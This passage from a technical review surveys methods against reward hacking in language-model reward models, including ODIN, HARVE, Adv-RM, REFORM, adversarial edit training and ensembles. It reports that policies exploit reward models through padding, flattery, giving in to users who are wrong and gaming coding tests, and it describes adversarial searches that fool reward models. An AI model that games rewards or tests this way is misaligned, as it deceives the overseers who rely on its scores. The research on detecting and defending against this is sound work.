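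This removes almost all correlation between the remaining reward and length. In the DPO comparison by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, ODIN produced the shortest responses, averaging 1,559 characters. Its length-corrected win rate was 48.3%, compared with 52.5% for RRM and 33.5% for the ordinary reward model. Its uncorrected win rate was 37.1%, four points below the ordinary reward model's. On MT-Bench it scored 8.39, slightly above RRM's 8.31.

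Using ODIN requires knowing in advance that length is the problem, and the method treats all of length's correlation with reward as spurious. In the example with 40 words per fact, a score uncorrelated with length could not measure the number of facts either. More generally, if true quality correlates with length at ρ, a score uncorrelated with length can correlate with quality at no more than √(1 − ρ²). This limit is 0.8 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.44 for ρ = 0.9. It holds for prompts like those in the training data, where length is informative about quality. A policy that pads heavily would weaken that relationship.

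*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of this drawback in real data. In 2025, Bu and colleagues tested two-head separation and also tried balancing the lengths in the training data. Both methods reduced the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response because of what the prompt asked for.

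### HARVE: editing the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues built RewardHackBench, which pairs each good response with a deliberately flawed version. They use some of these pairs to repair a reward model that has already been trained. The model computes reward as r = w · h, where h is the hidden state and w is the reward head's weights. Their four-step method, HARVE, changes only w.

1. Pick the three or four flaw patterns in the professional part of the benchmark on which the reward model does worst.
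2. For each pattern, find the pairs that fool it, meaning that the flawed response scores higher.
3. Average the difference in hidden state, flawed minus good, over those pairs, and scale it to length one. This gives a direction v for each pattern.
4. Subtract from w its component within the space that these directions span, multiplied by a strength α.

If P is the projection onto that space, the new weights are w − αPw. For any of the directions v, this multiplies w · v by (1 − α), so at α = 1 the average fooled pair ends in a tie. The good response moves ahead only when α exceeds 1, where HARVE turns the reward for the feature into a penalty instead of just removing it. At α = 1.25, the good response leads by a quarter of the margin by which it used to lose. The need for α above 1 explains why the best strength for all eight reward models was between 1.10 and 2.50.

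Accuracy on the targeted patterns rose by 15 to 36 points, according to the paper's results table. The table implies an average gain of 24.0 points, but the text gives 21.1. Fine-tuning on the same flawed pairs, mixed with general preference data, helped much less in most cases. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had misranked most pairs with missing caveats, improved from 64.8% to 89.5% on the wider category of flattery and missing caveats.

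The effect on other patterns was small and mixed. The paper's text reports an improvement for all eight reward models, but its table shows falls of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them. Average accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose for seven of the eight. RM-Bench is not a fully independent test, because Liu, Bo and colleagues considered its results when they chose α. Accuracy also fell in some individual domains. For example, the GRM model dropped from 36.2% to 28.9% in mathematics.

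HARVE takes its advance knowledge of flaws from examples instead of names, and a follow-up experiment suggests why this helps. Liu, Bo and colleagues estimated a general style direction by comparing long and short good responses. Removing that direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing the full flaw directions raised accuracy by 16.7 points, and removing only the part left after taking out the style direction raised it by 5.3. A developer who had diagnosed the problem as "polished style" and removed only the style direction would therefore have gained nothing. The researchers did not train a policy or run best-of-n with the edited reward models, so the effect on over-optimisation is unknown. The edit covers only a few directions in a hidden state with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an optimiser could still exploit the others.

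### When the feature is part of quality

A length correction that suits one set of prompts can fail on another, because length is irrelevant in a padded answer but essential in a complete proof. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested subtracting length bias with a probe, a small model that reads a feature from the hidden state. On RewardBench 2, which differs from the data used to fit the probe, the correction raised the correlation between length and one 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores from 0.37 to 0.44, and it made no significant difference for another model.

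Confidence is a harder case because its value depends on whether the response is right. A correct answer is usually better without needless hedging, but a wrong answer does more harm if it sounds certain. A reward model that ignored confidence would still rank correct answers above wrong ones, but it could not distinguish a wrong answer that admits uncertainty from one that sounds certain. A reward model that always penalised confidence would favour correct answers that hedge over those that don't. The reward model therefore has to judge confidence together with correctness, which it cannot do if training removes confidence as a separate feature.

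The same problem could affect HARVE when it targets missing caveats. An edit strong enough to reverse the direction might reward unnecessary caveats, and RewardHackBench has no category for that error. Crome can handle such cases better in principle, since its rewriting model can add necessary caveats and delete unnecessary ones, but this requires the rewriting model to recognise which caveats are necessary.

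### Features nobody listed

Removing one spurious feature may also push optimisation towards another. Suppose that, for a given amount of drift, a policy can gain 0.5 points of proxy reward through padding, 0.3 through flattery or 0.2 through better answers. Optimisation will favour padding, and if the developer removes the reward for length, it will favour flattery, so the answers still won't improve. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is a general risk when a reward model relies on several correlated features, and names flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. Human labels can train a reward model to favour flattery, since agreement with a user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer.

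These methods differ in how they handle flattery. ODIN does not address it, because it separates out only length. RRM treats a feature as an artifact only if it does not depend on the prompt, but whether a response agrees with the user does depend on the prompt. RRM's added pairs favour a response written for the prompt over one borrowed from another prompt, whether that response is flattering or honest, so they do not discourage flattery. InfoRM's training objective favours keeping any feature that helps predict the labels, including flattery if labellers preferred it. Crome could help if its rewriting model corrects responses that endorse a user's mistake, because the corrected version is then preferred even though it disagrees with the user. HARVE can target flattery, but only after someone has collected examples that fool the reward model.

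Lists of known biases have grown longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) handles five biases at once by adjusting selected neurons while the reward model scores a response. The number of neurons adjusted for each bias can take seven values, which gives 16,807 combinations, and the search tried 100 of them. A sixth bias would raise the total to 117,649. Before the method could target that bias, someone would have to notice it, or an adversarial search would have to find responses that exploit it.

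## Training on errors found by adversarial search

In adversarial search, a developer trains or steers a language model to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The developer then adds these to the preference data as rejected responses and retrains the reward model. The developer doesn't have to guess beforehand whether the errors will involve length, flattery or something else.

In Wahi's example with five outputs, an adversary seeking the highest proxy reward would first find output e, which scores 1.00 but is worth only 0.10. If retraining corrects that score, d becomes the top-scoring output at 0.92, ahead of c, which is actually the best. A second search would find d, and once its score is also corrected, even unlimited optimisation would lead to c.

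A real policy can produce far too many responses for a developer to correct one at a time, so each correction has to generalise to similar responses. The developer also needs a way to tell an overrated response from one that deserves its high score. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that human annotators could judge this, but Bukharin, Qian and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) that this would be expensive and difficult. Newer methods label responses automatically, and which errors they miss depends largely on how they do the labelling.

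### Adv-RM: setting two reward models against each other

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to expose the errors of the first. Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from the other, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reinforcement learning trains an adversarial policy to maximise

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

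r₁(x, y) − 25, otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average r₁ of the starting model's responses to the same prompt, and λ is between 8 and 12. (The paper prints the constant as −25, which would turn the deduction into a bonus, but its stated purpose is to make this case the worse one.)

The large λ matters because a simple gap between the scores does not show that a response is bad. The table gives four invented responses, with λ = 10 and T = 0.

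| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Gap | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it, the first much more | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Only the first model likes it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |
| Neither model likes it | −0.5 | −3.5 | 3 | −25.5 |
| Both models like it equally | 3 | 3 | 0 | −27 |

The first three responses have the same gap, but only the second is likely to be an error worth correcting, and it receives by far the highest reward.

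Bukharin and colleagues then filter the responses that the adversary produced during training. They keep a response only if r₁ exceeds the threshold and r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. If the ordinary values were normally distributed, about 2.5% of them would pass this second test. Each response they keep becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The chosen half comes from the starting model and has an above-average r₁, so that the pair doesn't teach the reward model to prefer a poor response.

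The team added around 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it in the same way. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

### When disagreement indicates poor quality

The accuracy of the automatic labels depends on whether responses that the second model scores very low are actually bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models trained on the same gold-labelled pairs in different random orders. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting model, so disagreement accounted for less than 1% of the variation in gold reward. The correlation rose in strength to −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy, which accounts for about half of the variation.

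On ordinary responses the two scores differ only slightly, and either model may be wrong, so the gap is a poor indicator of quality. The adversary produces large gaps, all in the same direction. Since r₁ was similar for both sets of responses, the correlation of −0.70 mostly reflects how low r₂ fell, which suggests that responses with a very low r₂ were usually poor. A wider range of gaps also makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

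Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding adversarial examples, but that subtracting it from the reward throughout policy training may mainly add noise. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because the penalty would also apply to the extreme responses that appear late in training, where disagreement does track quality.

### What the attacks found

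In the controlled test, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data, and the reward models under attack had 8 billion parameters. An attack counted as a strict success if the response had an above-average proxy score and a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and on every test prompt. Replacing words with synonyms, an older way to attack text classifiers, never achieved a strict success. Without the large λ, Adv-RM's success rate on the training prompts fell to 16%, and without the threshold it fell to zero.

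Ordinary optimisation was also a weak attack. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, and it met the strict standard on only 3% of training prompts. Many of its responses were still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM can therefore find errors that a policy in normal training would take much longer to reach. However, some of these may be errors that the policy would never reach, and correcting those would not help it.

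The team also attacked three leading public reward models. Human judges saw 50 responses from each attack and confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The errors were crude and included high scores for text with no real content or with incoherent passages. Attacks on the Skywork model worked only weakly on others, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other, so a developer can't simply reuse adversarial examples collected for someone else's reward model.

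### More stable training at three times the cost

In the main policy experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences and used them to optimise an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward training. It was also more stable than with RRM, which uses responses from other prompts, although RRM also performed well. In the controlled setting, Adv-RM improved the best gold reward during training only slightly, and its main benefit was that gold reward did not fall much afterwards.

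This benefit barely showed on RewardBench, where the average score rose from 83.29% to 83.99%, with a gain of 2.9 points on hard chat pairs and a loss of 1.1 on ordinary chat. Bukharin and colleagues had also used RewardBench to choose checkpoints. The small difference in accuracy on fixed responses accompanied a large difference in how long optimisation remained safe, which is further evidence that average accuracy is a poor guide to over-optimisation.

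The judges in the policy experiment were two language models and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and their reliability is uncertain. When the team attacked the Nemotron model, human judges confirmed 83% of the errors found, but Llama 405B, one of the two language-model judges, confirmed only 24%. A policy that learned to produce responses like the ones found in that attack might look better to these judges than to people.

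Adding adversarial examples beyond about 1,000 made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the examples are too alike, so the reward model overfits to them. If so, the limit is the variety of errors the search finds, and running the same adversary for longer won't help much.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Training an ordinary reward model took 32 GPU-hours and training a policy took 192, for a total of 224. Each adversarial round requires training another policy and another reward model, which adds 224 GPU-hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

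### Errors that both reward models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a response if every reward model overrates it. The adversary's reward steers the search away from such responses. In the table of invented scores, the response that both models rated at 3 received a reward of −27, less than a response that both models rated low. If that response were padding, the adversary would learn to avoid it, and the padding would never enter the training data as a rejected example.

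The two models are likely to share errors when they learn from the same preferences. In the earlier data set where every answer uses 40 words per fact, two reward models trained on the examples in different orders could both give some weight to length. Their disagreements would come from random differences in training and would not reveal the fault in the data. Training the second model on different data should help, but human labels often favour long or flattering answers, so different data sets may well produce the same preference.

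Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on exactly these kinds of error. Their own adversary attacks a single reward model and has to evade a detector, which reads the reward model's hidden state and estimates whether a response is genuinely good. During later policy training, the detector cuts the reward of suspicious responses. Beigi and colleagues also tried using their adversary's responses to retrain the reward model instead. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

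| Method | Gives in to a user who is wrong | Helpfulness | Games the tests in coding tasks | Length of summaries in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 142 |
| Ordinary reward model, PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 341 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 198 |
| Retraining on the new adversary's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 184 |
| Detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 157 |

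Adv-RM removed a good part of each problem, so it can't have missed these errors entirely. It still did worse than the detector, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to biases shared by its two reward models. Their figures suggest that these biases explain less than half of the gap. Replacing Adv-RM's search with theirs, while still retraining the reward model, lowered the rate of giving in by 4.5 points. Replacing retraining with the detector lowered it by another 6.7 points. In coding, the same two changes gave improvements of 4.1 and 13.9 points.

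Retraining may be a weaker way to use adversarial examples than a dedicated detector. But the conditions of the comparison favoured the detector. Beigi and colleagues checked the detector's examples of good responses against task-specific measures of ground truth, which Adv-RM does not use, and they were comparing their own method with a competitor's.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies adversarial training to models that check reasoning step by step. Its motivation is that a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss the subtler mistakes that the model it checks makes as it improves.

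### REFORM: using the reward model to find its own errors

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which takes its labels from the policy that writes the responses and so doesn't need a second reward model. For example, if a policy reliably refuses harmful requests, its responses to such requests should count as good, whatever score the reward model gives them. REFORM searches for both good responses that score too low and bad ones that score too high.

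To find an underrated good response, REFORM starts with a policy trained on the preference data. At each position, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the response so far with each of the five added, and the method picks the token that minimises

r(x, response so far + token) − α · log π(token),

where the second term keeps the text reasonably fluent. The response ends up with a low score, but every token in it was a likely choice for a well-behaved policy. To find an overrated bad response, Pathmanathan and Huang train a second policy on the same preferences with the labels reversed, and choose the tokens that raise the score. In both cases the reward model has to judge unfinished text, though it learned from complete responses, so its guidance is only approximate.

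REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work found strongly influence reward training. It keeps new good responses that score below the pair's original rejected response, and new bad ones that score above the original chosen response. It then combines each kept response with that original response to form a correctly labelled pair, and trains a new reward model on the old and new pairs.

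The experiments used two data sets of safety preferences. The first grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 and the second from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10%, because one original pair can yield two new ones. RRM, by comparison, expanded both data sets eightfold.

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter good responses by padding them, repeating or capitalising harmful words, or misspelling them. They then counted the pairs that the reward model had got right before the change but got wrong after it. The 2026 conference version of their paper reports an average improvement of 35% to 45% on this measure across two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, but a slight loss for capitalisation. REFORM was also more robust than RRM on average. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first data set and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. Each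 data set had 512 test pairs, so these falls amount to three and nine pairs, too few to rule out chance.

Retraining from scratch was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on the second data set dropped to 51.5%, barely above guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the hidden states raised this only to 52.3%. The adversarial pairs are a small and unusual sample, and a reward model trained only on them quickly loses what it learned from ordinary pairs.

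### What REFORM leaves to the policy

REFORM is better at finding good responses that the reward model underrates than bad ones that it overrates. Considering ten or more candidate tokens from the policy at each step uncovered more of the overrated responses but made them less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five. This weakness matters for reducing over-optimisation because optimisation pushes a policy towards overrated responses, whereas underrating a good response only makes the policy less likely to produce it.

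Many of the underrated responses that REFORM finds are also clumsy, with misspellings or rambling sentences. Labelling a garbled refusal as better than a fluent harmful answer is reasonable in a safety data set, but it also trains the reward model to penalise garbled text less. Pathmanathan and Huang respond that the starting policy writes readable text, and that a KL penalty, or sampling directly from that policy, keeps the output readable. The weaker penalty on garbled text is therefore safe only as long as something else limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

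The REFORM policy experiments used only limited optimisation. Using the REFORM reward model for best-of-16 sampling, PPO with early stopping, and DPO produced responses that Gemini rated as slightly less harmful, with similar readability. Best-of-16 sampling reaches a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats, and none of the runs measured gold reward under heavy optimisation. The experiments show that REFORM does little harm to ordinary training, but they are weak evidence that it delays over-optimisation.

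The searches confirm that reward models differ in their errors. REFORM found that the Qwen reward model was weak at handling several languages, but did not find this weakness in the Mistral one. A fixed list of likely flaws written with one model in mind could easily have missed this weakness.

### Training on small edits

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, get their labels more cheaply. Scrambling a response or inserting an irrelevant sentence should never make it better, so a reward model that raises the score is wrong, and no other model has to confirm it. For a response y and a damaged version y′, they add this penalty to the usual loss:

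w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

If the original scores 2.0 and the damaged version scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w, where the weight w sets how strongly the penalty affects training. If the damaged version scores 1.5, the penalty is zero, since a lower score is acceptable.

They used the penalty with three ways of corrupting the text: simple edits to letters and words, token swaps that the reward model's gradients predict will raise the score, and inserted sentences. A fourth method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the numbers that represent each token instead of the text, shifting them slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. The fifth trains the reward model to give paraphrases equal scores, much as Wu and colleagues did. A combined version uses the other four methods without paraphrasing.

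Tamber and colleagues then attacked 3-billion-parameter reward models with searches that went much further than the single edits used in training. Each search edited a rejected response for up to 512 rounds, testing up to 256 candidates per round, and succeeded if the response scored higher than the chosen one. One search used swaps that were plausible in context according to a language model, a type of edit that no training method had included. For inserted sentences, they tested whether an irrelevant sentence raised the score of a good response. The table gives success rates in per cent for training at medium strength. Lower is better in every column except the last.

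| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentences | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
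| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

### How far robustness carries over

Robustness carried over well between similar kinds of attack. Training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success of simple edits by 20 points, and as Tamber and colleagues made this training stronger, robustness to simple edits also rose, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Training on swaps or simple edits did little to protect against inserted sentences, but training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that weakness and gave some protection against edits.

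Even this pattern depended on the type of model. When Tamber and colleagues ran the same tests on rerankers, which order search results by relevance, training on inserted sentences gave no protection against edits, and training on simple edits made inserted sentences slightly more effective as attacks.

Paraphrase training hardly helped, although it had made Wu and colleagues' reward model steadier under many other changes. Their benchmark applied each change once, without searching for the most damaging version. A modest gain in steadiness may be enough to pass such a test but not to withstand hundreds of rounds of search.

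The combined training did better because its parts cover different failures. Edits and swaps change the existing text, while insertions add an irrelevant sentence and leave the rest intact, so a reward model can learn to resist one kind of change without resisting the other. The parts also reinforced each other, as the combined reward model resisted simple edits better than the one trained only on simple edits, and gradient-guided swaps better than the one trained only on those swaps.

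The model trained most strongly on gradient-guided swaps alone resisted some attacks better than the combined model did at medium strength, with almost the same benchmark accuracy. Simple edits succeeded against it 30% of the time and gradient-guided swaps 42%, both well below the combined model's rates. Inserted sentences worked 1% of the time, against 0.03% for the combined model. Combining methods therefore gives broader protection for a moderate amount of training, but it doesn't replace stronger training against a particular attack.

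Plausible swaps succeeded at least 96% of the time against every model in the table, though the combined training raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83. Some of these successes may not be errors, because enough sensible word changes can turn a bad response into a better one. In a related test, Tamber and colleagues found that a smaller search budget made adversarial training look much more effective than it was.

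A policy is unlikely to scramble its own words during training, so a reward model's resistance to such edits matters for over-optimisation only if it reflects more reliable scoring in general. There is some evidence that it does. A language-model judge slightly preferred policies trained on the combined reward models, with a KL penalty, to those trained on the ordinary one.

Larger reward models still need this kind of training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family trained on 26 million preference pairs. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as the models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

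## Using more computation: ensembles, larger models and written reasoning

Adversarial training uses extra computation to find a reward model's errors. Developers can also use extra computation to judge each response more carefully, by combining the scores of several reward models, training a larger model on far more data, or having the model write an assessment before it decides. These changes usually raise accuracy, but they delay over-optimisation only if they remove errors that a policy would exploit.

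### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores into one reward:

mean: the average of the scores

worst case: the lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: the average − λ · the variance of the scores

The table applies them to four invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

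| Response | Three scores | True quality | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Unusual, excellent answer | 4.5, 3.0, 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Answer with a flaw that one model misses | 8.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.00 | −2.11 |
| Padded answer that all three overrate | 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.40 | 3.50 |

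Each rule picks a different winner among the first three responses. The mean picks the flawed answer, because a single score of 8 outweighs two low ones. The worst case picks the ordinary answer, because one model underrates the excellent one. The uncertainty-weighted score picks the excellent answer, though with λ = 1 it would pick the ordinary one. When the padded answer is included, all three rules pick it, because the models make the same mistake.

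Averaging the models' scores improves the estimate of quality. If three models make independent errors of equal spread, the error of their mean has a third of the variance of a single model's error. Taking the lowest score gives a biased estimate. With normally distributed errors, it falls on average 0.85 standard deviations below the truth for three models and 1.16 for five. This pessimism is useful because it lowers the reward most where the models disagree most, so the policy has less to gain there. But it also lowers the reward for good responses on which the models disagree, and Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement is a weak indicator of quality on ordinary responses.

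Taking the lowest score in an ensemble also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training allows all of a model's scores for a prompt to shift by any constant, and a model whose scores are shifted up by 10 will almost never supply the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. *BaseReward* later found that the same penalty did not improve accuracy, but an ensemble needs it to make the models' scores comparable.

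### Ensembles against random errors

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The members of each ensemble started from the same language model and trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the initial reward head and the order of the examples. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 46,000 prompts, and in half of the conditions they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the main proxies had 44 million.

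The experiments used best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. At that point, the ensembles achieved about 30% more gold reward than the average single proxy, and about 75% more when the labels were noisy. Gold reward did not fall with worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scoring, but it did fall with mean scoring when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two pessimistic rules reduced the decline in gold reward, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. When the policy maximised the mean score, it partly exploited disagreement between the ensemble members, moving towards responses that some members scored far higher than others. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about two and a half times under the mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted score.

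Adding a fourth model to the ensemble helped noticeably, but adding a fifth hardly helped. Ensembles still outperformed single models when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so ensembling and using a larger reward model can each help.

The noisy-label condition suits ensembles, though, because random flips give the five models little reason to err in the same direction.

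### Why the members share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

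The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest ones ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's top choices. The preference pairs determined how the models scored familiar responses, but their scores for unfamiliar ones depended heavily on pretraining.

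Separate pretraining therefore produced better ensembles. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest models, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's on 85.3% of prompts, on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining scores mattered little, and the mean was usually among the best. This differs from Coste and colleagues' result, probably because n stopped at 64, or 3.2 nats, and the labels had no added noise.

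Reinforcement learning optimised further against the reward models and caused over-optimisation. This was most common with single models and rarest with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, where it occurred only at the smallest reward model size. These runs were evaluated with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. A second evaluation, using Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, showed more reward hacking, so the T5 evaluator had probably learned some of the same errors as the ensembles.

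The remaining errors were common to all members of the ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses in the data, but about 50% of responses after reinforcement learning with an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the source.

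Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but they tend to underestimate it far from those data. Members that start from the same pretrained model initially represent an unfamiliar response with the same features. If longer summaries were slightly better in the training pairs, every member may predict that even longer ones are better still. Pretraining the members separately gives them different features, but the preference data still contain the same trend.

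A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k members has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the errors of any two ensemble members have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five members leaves 60% of the variance of a single model, and adding more members cannot bring it below 50%.

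*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective, using an ensemble of reward models drawn independently from one training process. As the ensemble grows, this policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy optimised against the average score of the reward models that process produces. The ensemble therefore removes reward hacking in the limit if that average equals the true reward, but if the average is biased, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more exactly.

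The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but in the worst case the constant in front grows as exp(2R/τ)/τ, where R is the largest absolute score and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. For R = 2, this is about 55 when τ = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ when τ = 0.1. The theorem explains why averaging helps against independent errors, but it gives no useful guarantee for a small ensemble under hard optimisation. The paper's experiments compare optimisation methods and do not test ensembles.

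### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring each response with five separate models takes five times the memory and computation of using one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights. It fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model, then averages each parameter across them to make a single model. If the models differed only in a linear reward head, the averaged model's score would be exactly the mean of their scores. When the rest of the network differs too, its score approximates that mean. The approximation works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to remain compatible.

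After training, WARM therefore takes no more computation to run than one reward model. But the averaged model gives only one score, so disagreement between the members can't be used to lower the reward. The members also have to share a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the most shared error in that case.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three linear reward heads to one language model and used the lowest of the three scores. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy by PPO for 15 epochs and measured gold reward with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. When the policy was trained against a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model did about as well as a full ensemble of three reward models, and it needed only one epoch of reward training, compared with three for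 each member of the full ensemble.

Heads on the same hidden states might disagree usefully, though this is not obvious. One reason is that training changes a head's weights only along directions that distinguish responses in the data. Along other directions, each head keeps its random starting weights, so the heads can differ on features that did not vary in the data. But if the shared hidden state represents a padded answer and a thorough one alike, no head can score them differently.

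Ensembles have since become a standard baseline for newer methods such as InfoRM and GRM, which mostly beat them with a single reward model. These comparisons come from the papers that introduced the newer methods, but they still make it hard to justify using several ordinary reward models instead of one that is better trained.

### Larger models and more preference data

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and recent projects have used far more data than its 100,000 pairs.

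*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People checked part of the data closely, and language models used those checks as a guide for curating the rest. The team trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks, so good data can make up for a much smaller model, at least in accuracy.

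*WorldPM* (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference examples from public forums. Detection of deceptive answers improved steadily with more data and larger models, while judgements of factual knowledge improved only once the models were large. Scale brought no clear improvement on subjective preferences. The trained models were also good starting points for further training on smaller preference sets, with gains of more than 5% on many subtasks.

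*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) adds a pre-training stage before training the reward model on preferences. Its method, POLAR, samples responses from a large and varied set of policies and trains the reward model to tell the policies apart. The model learns to give higher scores to responses that are more consistent with a target policy. This stage needs no human labels, so the training data can be very large. The resulting models have 1.8 to 7 billion parameters.

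These projects provide different amounts of evidence about optimisation. The main results of *WorldPM* are losses and accuracies on fixed comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* adds best-of-n tests and some policy training. The POLAR team used its reward models to train policies from the Qwen, Llama and InternLM families, and reports better performance on a range of tasks. A better final policy shows that the reward model was good enough for the amount of optimisation in that run, but it is little evidence of where gold reward would have peaked if the run had continued. None of the three projects measures that peak in its main results.

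High accuracy also does not guarantee that a reward model is hard to fool, since the sentences Tamber and colleagues inserted fooled the larger Skywork models more often than the smaller ones.

### Judges that reason before deciding

A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text. Developers can train it to name the better of two responses immediately, or to write an assessment first. Writing an assessment uses more computation per judgement, but lets the model check facts or compare the responses point by point.

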